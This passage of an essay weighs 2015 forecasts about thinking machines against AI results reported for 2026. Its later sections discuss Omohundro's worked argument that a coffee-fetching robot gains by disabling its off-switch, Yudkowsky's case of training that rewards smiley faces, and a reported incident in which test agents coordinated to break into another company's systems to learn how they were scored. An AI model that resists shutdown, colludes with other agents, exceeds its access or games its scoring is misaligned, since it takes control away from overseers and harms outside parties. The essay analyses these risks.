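where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had something like this law inside it, a little extra training should be enough for it to report the force on a planet. It reported the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues also ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Applied to the network's forces, it produced a meaningless equation, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The network seemed to have acquired a collection of shortcuts that worked for predicting positions and for little else.

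This is close to what Gopnik would have predicted, but a later reply makes it look less inevitable. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) kept the general design and changed the training conditions. They had the network output positions as continuous numbers and added noise to the positions it learned from, so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve, and it formed representations of Newton's forces instead.

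Statistical training can therefore arrive at the more general description. Here it did so after people had, in effect, built in the assumption that the future depends only on the present state and not on a long history. That assumption leaves out most of the physics, but it is very helpful, and physicists needed a long time to find it. Marcus might claim the result as support for his view. He bet in 2015 that progress would come from understanding the "priors" that evolution built into the brain, which let us make sense of the world from very limited data. A restriction to recent positions is a prior in this sense, though Liu and colleagues took theirs from physics and not from the study of brains.

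### Choosing what to test

Someone had to think of that restriction. Gopnik's fourth reason, which she considered "the really hard problem", is the difficulty of deciding which of infinitely many hypotheses are worth testing. She conceded that machines could already evaluate a hypothesis very well. For example, a program can calculate how probable a claim about ocean temperature and hurricanes is, given the data. Preschoolers are good at choosing hypotheses, she wrote, sometimes better than adults, and scientists had barely begun to understand how they do it.

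Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this ability in *TasteVal*. Models and people worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill did not count. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The ability to choose informative experiments is a large part of what Gopnik was asking for.

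Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Epoch AI graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

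These results can be reconciled. In *TasteVal*, someone had already posed the problem, and comparing efficiency requires agreement on what counts as success. Epoch AI's graders also cared about which findings were worth reporting, and a model can't judge that without a sense of what matters to somebody. The 3-SAT proof is more like *TasteVal*, because the model found an approach that no person had found, but to a question that Impagliazzo and Paturi had asked 27 years before.

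Even in mathematics, AI solves only some problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems the company gave them before its large release of proofs in October. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow still expects that P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, will need new techniques that AI "won't come up with on its own". He presents this as a belief, and with some modesty, because in 2022 he did not imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

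### Models beside actual children

Gopnik and her colleagues have also compared machines with children directly, by giving both the same test. In *KiVA* (2024), Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, including Gopnik, showed children, adults and models pictures of an everyday object before and after a change in color, size or number, or a rotation or reflection. Participants first had to say what kind of change it was, then specify it exactly, and finally choose the picture that showed the same change in a different object. Models usually recognized what had changed. They did worse at saying how it had changed, and worse still at applying the rule to the new object, especially with number, rotation and reflection. Children as young as three could do the task, and children did clearly better than the models.

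The strongest model in that comparison was OpenAI's o1, which is now old. A more recent test, *BabyVision* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses 388 visual puzzles that need almost no language, such as following a line through a tangle or finding the piece that fits. When it appeared in January 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent. Adults scored 94.1 percent, and six-year-olds also did better than the model. Several generations of models have come out since January, so these scores are a poor guide to the best systems of December. They do show that the gap Gopnik described was still there eleven years later, in systems that could write software and solve hard mathematical problems.

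Gopnik has since turned from how smart the machines are to what kind of thing they are. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that these models resemble writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use what others have learned, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents in the making. This develops her earlier point about predigested data into a theory. An earlier paper with Yiu and Eunice Kosoy, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), gives an example of what she thinks such a technology lacks. Participants asked to draw a circle without a compass could choose a ruler, which belongs with compasses, or a teapot, which has a round bottom. Children tended to see that the teapot would work, while the language models of the day did so less reliably.

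The theory explains well why a model knows so much. It explains the 3-SAT algorithm less well, because the algorithm was in no library for the model to pass on. We can still call the system that found it a cultural technology, since it depended on mathematics people had written down, but then the term no longer implies that the system can't innovate.

### Marcus's list

Of the three, Marcus made the predictions that are easiest to check, because he named specific tasks. No machine in 2015 could pass an eighth-grade science exam, write an essay good enough for a freshman composition class, or read everything on the web about war and plan a decent campaign.

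In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) report that their program Aristo correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on the eighth-grade exam. Three years earlier, the best entry in a public contest on similar questions had scored about 59 percent. As for essays, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of invented students. The markers failed to notice 94 percent of them and on average gave them higher grades than real students got.

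Marcus had offered three routes to such abilities: faster machines, better learning algorithms with more data, or an understanding of what evolution put into the human brain. He bet on the third, but machines passed the two exams by the first and second. He could answer that passing an exam is not the commonsense understanding he had in mind, but that would make the exams poor examples. The military campaign remains open, mainly because there is no accepted way to grade one without fighting it.

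## Schank and Dyson: no understanding and nothing to fear

Schank's complaint about the machines of 2015 resembles Marcus's, but he also used it to argue that nobody needs to fear them. In his Edge answer, Schank divided AI into two kinds. In the first, researchers study how a person does something and build a program that does it the same way. The second uses "really fast statistics-based computing" without trying to copy how a person would do it. Schank worked on the first kind. He said very few others still did, because the "expert systems" of the 1980s, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, had been oversold, which ended the funding.

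Schank's history of chess programs is selective. He wrote that early programs tried to out-compute their opponents, and that researchers began to imitate expert players when that failed. He does not mention that out-computing eventually succeeded, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Language models also blur his division, because they are produced by very fast statistics about what people have written.

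### Watson and the gymnast's leg

Schank's evidence that such computing involves no understanding was one clue from the February 2011 *Jeopardy!* match between Watson and the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. The clue, in the category "Olympic Oddities", asked for the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won gold on the parallel bars in 1904. Eyser had lost a leg when a train ran over him, as The Jeopardy! Fan's *An odd clue about an Olympic Oddity* recounts, and he competed on a wooden one. *A Forgotten Turner Classic* (Prager, 2024) reports that he won six medals in a single day. In Schank's version, a human opponent guessed that Eyser was missing an arm, Watson then said "What is a leg?", and it lost because it failed to note that the leg was missing.

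That is close to what happened. Lefkow's *IBM computer, Jeopardy! champ tied after first day* (2011), a report of the broadcast, attributes the same words to Watson. The opponent was Jennings, but accounts of his guess differ. Lieberman (2011), in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, says it was a hand, while Brad Templeton (2011), in *Watson, come here, I want you*, remembers an arm, as Schank did. Templeton adds that the host at first accepted "leg" and the judges overruled him. From a person, "leg" would have counted as a correction of Jennings's guess, but Watson could not hear the other players, so it could not have been correcting anyone. The producers cut the acceptance and reversal, and in the broadcast clip that MIT OpenCourseWare transcribes, the host refuses the answer.

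No contestant got the clue right. Jennings knew what kind of thing would count as an oddity but not which one Eyser had. Watson found the right part of the body but missed what was odd about it. David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, agreed with Schank on this, explaining in eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies* (2011) that the computer "wouldn't know that a missing leg is odder than anything else". More generally, Lieberman thought, Watson could not tell whether someone had written down a statement in its stored text just because it was true or because it was unusual.

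Schank was wrong, though, to write that Watson "depends on Google", because the rules barred it from the web during play. As Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain in *Building Watson*, it used its own software to search encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports, literary works and other texts that IBM had stored in advance. IBM had enlarged this collection with text from the web, so one could argue that Watson was effectively a version of Google. The New Atlantis (2011) took roughly that view and called Watson essentially search engine technology with some basic language processing on top.

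But search alone played badly. Wrong answers cost money on *Jeopardy!*, so a player has to know when not to answer. Suppose a program has the right answer to 40 percent of the clues. If its confidence scores are unrelated to whether its answers are right, it will be right 40 percent of the time however seldom it presses the buzzer. With perfect confidence scores, it could answer only the highest-scoring half of the clues and be right 80 percent of the time. Ferrucci and colleagues tried plain text search with the search engine's scores as the measure of confidence, and the results were close to those of the program with uninformative scores. Watson generated several hundred candidate answers for each clue and used more than 100 techniques in all to find, test and rank them. Keyword search helped produce the candidates, but it does not describe how Watson chose among them.

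Even so, a program can estimate well how likely its answer is to be right without understanding the question. In the category "U.S. Cities", a clue asked for the city whose two largest airports are named for a World War II hero and a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson said Toronto. The New Atlantis points out that no word in the clue is strongly associated with Chicago, so a player has to work out the two facts and combine them. Watson gave its answer a low confidence score and, as Templeton notes, bet only a small amount on it.

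Schank wrote that Watson would have no idea what was being asked if the question were why a disabled person would perform in the Olympics, which is harder than the question on the show. The leading language models of 2026 answer questions like this sensibly, including what the athlete might have felt and how a crowd might react. Schank could reply that they are still only processing text. But then he would deny understanding even to a program that got everything right, so Watson's mistake was never his real evidence.

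### A program that tells stories

Schank was building the kind of machine he preferred, a program meant to act like a good friend and tell you the right story at the right time. He and his colleagues had collected thousands of video stories about subjects such as defense, medicine and programming. People indexed each story by the points it made, the ideas it refuted, the speaker's goals and the problems that got in the way. When a user is trying to do something, the program compares an index of the user's situation with the story indexes and plays the best match. Schank called this AI and thought it copied how people organize their memories. He asked himself whether it was a computer that thinks and answered "Not exactly", because the program doesn't know what it is saying and only people can do the indexing.

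Schank's argument about indexing is out of date. A language model can read a story and list its point, the speaker's goals and the obstacles, and Kosko's agents do something similar when they pick out the concepts in a text and map the causal links between them. If indexing was the step that required thought, Schank would need another reason to say the program falls short.

Schank (2008) recalled in *AI?* that in the 1970s and 1980s he used to tell reporters machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime, which "seemed a safe answer since no one could ever tell me I was wrong". By 2008 he no longer expected this in his lifetime or his grandson's, mainly because people don't know how they do what they do. Expert systems had relied on rules that specialists could state, and every added rule made the programs slower, whereas real experts get faster as they learn more. He predicted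 specialized machines instead, such as one with information on every shipping accident and its causes that would make a poor companion.

In a September 2015 interview, Schank gave a different explanation. He said that he had not foreseen how the overhyped field would lose its funding, and that there had been no money for his kind of AI for 30 years (Faggella, 2015, *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI*). Both explanations assume that machines would become intelligent by copying people. Language models came from the approach he had dismissed, and they are generalists, nearly the opposite of his shipping expert.

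### The servant that nobody had built

Schank's description of a household robot can serve as a forecast, because he listed what the robot would have to do. It would have to understand what you tell it, learn from its mistakes and find its way around your home, without breaking things or being annoying. Schank wrote that all of this was "way beyond anything we can do". He thought the robot would need a deep understanding of human interaction to make sense of a remark like "Robot, you overcooked that again".

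By late 2026, a language model could produce that remark, working out what went wrong with dinner and suggesting a shorter cooking time, but controlling a body was harder. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, now measures how well language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Anthropic found in July that such models mostly fail when they have to drive the robot's joints themselves. They can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate controller that has already learned to move.

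Models made for robots do better. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 the same month, with a video of robots screwing in a lightbulb and tying up a garbage bag, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google DeepMind's own figures showed the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

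Schank was right that a useful robot servant was a long way off. He expected understanding to be the obstacle, but robot hands took longer to develop.

### Does a machine need needs to be dangerous?

Schank's case against fear depends on inferring that a machine cannot be dangerous because it understands nothing and needs nothing. He argued that real servants can be annoying because they have human needs, which computers lack. He told readers not to worry about a robot "chatting up other robot servants and forming a union", since nobody would have a reason to build in that capability. Kosko's remark that sums are unlikely to "wake up" reflects the same view, that the danger begins when a machine starts to want things for itself.

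Seven years earlier, Schank had written that a truly intelligent machine would need driving goals and a personality that nobody had artificially installed. On that view, only unintelligent machines lack needs, so their lack of needs offers no reassurance about the intelligent machines people were worried about.

Pinker made a fuller case that thinking machines are nothing to fear. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal itself comes from elsewhere. In his view, despots and serial killers want power or blood because of how natural selection shaped one species of primate, and people who imagine that a clever machine would want the same are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto it. He also expected engineers to build in safeguards, as they had with table saws and space heaters. He called progress "hype-defyingly slow" and thought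 there would be plenty of time to learn from each version. He considered the possibility that a malevolent person would try to cause mass destruction with robots, but argued that such a person would need a team of perfectly secret and competent accomplices. That argument is weaker now that AI agents can do much of the work of a team.

Three other contributors gave reasons to worry that do not require a machine to have human needs. Stuart Russell wrote on Edge that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". In the standard theory, a machine picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

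EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

P is the machine's estimate of how likely each outcome is, and U is a scoring rule that someone has given it. More intelligence improves P and the search for a good action, but it doesn't correct U. Suppose Schank's robot gets a higher score the sooner it brings the coffee. One route takes 40 seconds, and another takes 35 but knocks over a vase. If U doesn't mention the vase, the robot takes the faster route, even though it doesn't resent its owner or want anything its owner didn't ask for. A smarter robot will find more such shortcuts.

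Russell therefore called for research on value alignment, which means making a machine's goals match what people want. He suggested that a robot might infer its owner's values by watching. For example, it could learn that a person who makes coffee every morning likes it, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell was fairly hopeful, partly because companies would have a strong economic incentive to solve the problem, a view somewhat like Pinker's trust in engineers. But he did not think anyone yet understood how much more harm a small error in a machine's values might do as the machine became more capable. This problem doesn't arise with a table saw, which can't search for ways around its guard.

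Pinker had asked why an intelligent system would want to disable its safeguards. Omohundro started from the same premise, that goals are separate from reasoning, but reached the opposite conclusion. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics* (2015), he argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to avoid being turned off and to acquire computing power, copies of itself and money. Suppose a robot sent to fetch coffee scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if not, and has a 90 percent chance of success as long as it stays on. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it can disable the switch without any penalty, its expected score rises to 0.9, so it has a reason to do so even without an alpha-male psychology. The argument assumes that the machine weighs its options in this way and has access to the switch.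 One has to test whether a trained neural network behaves like that.

Omohundro thought it possible to control such machines. He used Lloyd's calculation that even a quantum computer the size of the universe could not have found a hard 500-bit cryptographic key in the time since the big bang. Security based on mathematics could therefore hold against any intelligence. He added that the computer systems of 2015 were "woefully inadequate" by that standard.

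In *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a difficulty for Pinker's plan to learn from each version. He argued that we get what we programmed, which may not be what we wanted. In his example, an AI is trained on pictures of happy, smiling people, labeled as good. At first it makes people smile and passes every test. Once it is clever enough, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces, which fit the examples as well as people do and are easier to produce. The scenario is deliberately extreme, and a modern language model can recognize that nobody wants this. But an AI can recognize what people want without aiming at it, and the tests in the story would not reveal this until too late.

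An incident in 2026 gave these arguments some support. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in August on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Hundreds of agents that should have been isolated from one another had coordinated the attack, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

This is uncomfortably close to Schank's joke about the union. The cooperation happened even though nobody had a reason to build it in, and it served an aim that no one would call a human need. The incident fits Russell's and Omohundro's views better than Schank's or Pinker's, though it was far from the catastrophe Yudkowsky described.

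METR's other finding is more favorable to the skeptics. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong aims. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and it gave less credit to safeguards or to training in good values. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Schank and Pinker could say that they were still right about the level of danger eleven years later. But the risk was low mainly because of the models' limits, which are shrinking, while Pinker had counted on slow progress and sensible engineering.

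### Dyson's way out

Freeman Dyson argued in three sentences that he had nothing useful to add. He believed that thinking machines did not exist and were not likely to in the foreseeable future. If he was wrong, "as I often am", then his thoughts about the question were irrelevant, and if he was right, "the whole question is irrelevant".

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quoted the answer in full in *What I think about What to Think About Machines That Think* (Häggström, 2015). He enjoyed its wit and humility but found little or nothing of substance in it. His description is fair, but the argument is worth testing because many people reason the same way at greater length.

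If Dyson was wrong and thinking machines were on their way, the question would matter a great deal, and only his own thoughts about it would be in doubt. Even so, someone can be wrong in a forecast and still have something useful to say about the subject, as Dyson's career illustrates. In a book review for the *New York Review of Books*, which Häggström had quoted in 2014, Dyson admits that in 1967 he wrongly concluded from his work on the stability of matter that a certain kind of particle could not exist. Experimenters at CERN later found it in large numbers. His proof about ordinary matter was still good, but he had mistakenly applied it to particles that are too heavy and short-lived to form part of such matter.

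Even if Dyson was right, thinking machines could still be worth preparing for, because he claimed only that they were unlikely in the foreseeable future. People buy fire insurance even though a fire is unlikely. The foreseeable future may also be short. Russell recalled that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Ernest Rutherford confidently asserted that nobody would ever extract atomic energy in a practical way. One case proves little, and Pinker gave examples of the opposite error, such as nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities, which experts had announced and which never came. Together, the examples support Bostrom's advice on Edge to spread probability over a wide range of arrival dates for thinking machines.

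Yudkowsky repeats another of Russell's arguments, about a radio message from an advanced alien civilization that says it will arrive in sixty years. Nobody would dismiss the message because sixty years is a long time. The analogy works well against people who grant that thinking machines are coming but say they are far off. It works less well against Dyson, who did not expect them to come.

For him, the better reply is a calculation of expected costs. Let p be the chance that dangerous thinking machines arrive within the period, d the amount by which early preparation reduces the chance of disaster if they do, L the cost of that disaster and C the cost of preparing. Preparation is worthwhile when

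p × d × L > C

With invented values of 5 percent for p, 2 percentage points for d and $100 million for C, p × d is 0.001, and preparing pays if the disaster would cost more than $100 billion. If p is 0.1 percent, the threshold rises to $5 trillion, which is still small compared with the "species-ending problems" that Russell had in mind. So even if Dyson was right that thinking machines were unlikely, the question would still deserve some money and attention.

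The doubtful number is d. If nobody can do anything useful until the machines are nearly here, d is close to zero for early work, and it makes sense to wait. This argument would have defended Dyson's position better than the one he gave. Yudkowsky supplied part of it when he conceded that the algorithms of 2015 were not smart enough to show most of the problems he foresaw, so nobody could test solutions on them. But Russell was already describing how machines might learn people's wishes from their behavior, which he related to the older problem of finding out people's preferences. Developers now train language models partly on people's judgments, so at least one line of thought from that time has proved useful.
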